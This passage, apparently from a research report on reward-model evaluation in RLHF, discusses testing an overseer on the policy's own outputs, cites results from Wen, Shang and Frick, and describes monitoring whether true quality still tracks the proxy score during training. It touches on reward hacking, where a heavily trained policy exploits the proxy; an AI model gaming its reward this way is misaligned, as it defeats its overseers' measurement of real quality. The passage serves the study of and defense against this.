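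The outputs used to test an overseer should come from the policy being trained, because those outputs enter the update. Evidence that this improves predictions is mixed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the policy's own outputs predicted PPO results slightly better than accuracy on other models' outputs (a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.53 to 0.61), but it predicted best-of-n results no better. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on the prompts used for training was much more predictive than accuracy on RewardBench 2. Separate results for each type of prompt would also show the weak domains that Frick and colleagues found informative.

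With a fixed number of outputs to grade, Wen and colleagues generally got better predictions by taking more outputs from fewer prompts. When they instead fixed the number of comparisons by imperfect graders, taking more outputs per prompt helped up to a point for best-of-n but had no clear benefit for PPO.

The evaluator would need to repeat the measurements during training, because a table made from the reference policy's outputs can't cover the very rare ones that a heavily trained policy may mostly write. A fresh sample from the current policy can include those outputs, and comparing each sample with the last shows whether true quality is still rising with the proxy score. If their covariance falls to zero or turns negative, the developer should stop training or correct the overseer, even if the overseer's accuracy on the original test set hasn't changed.
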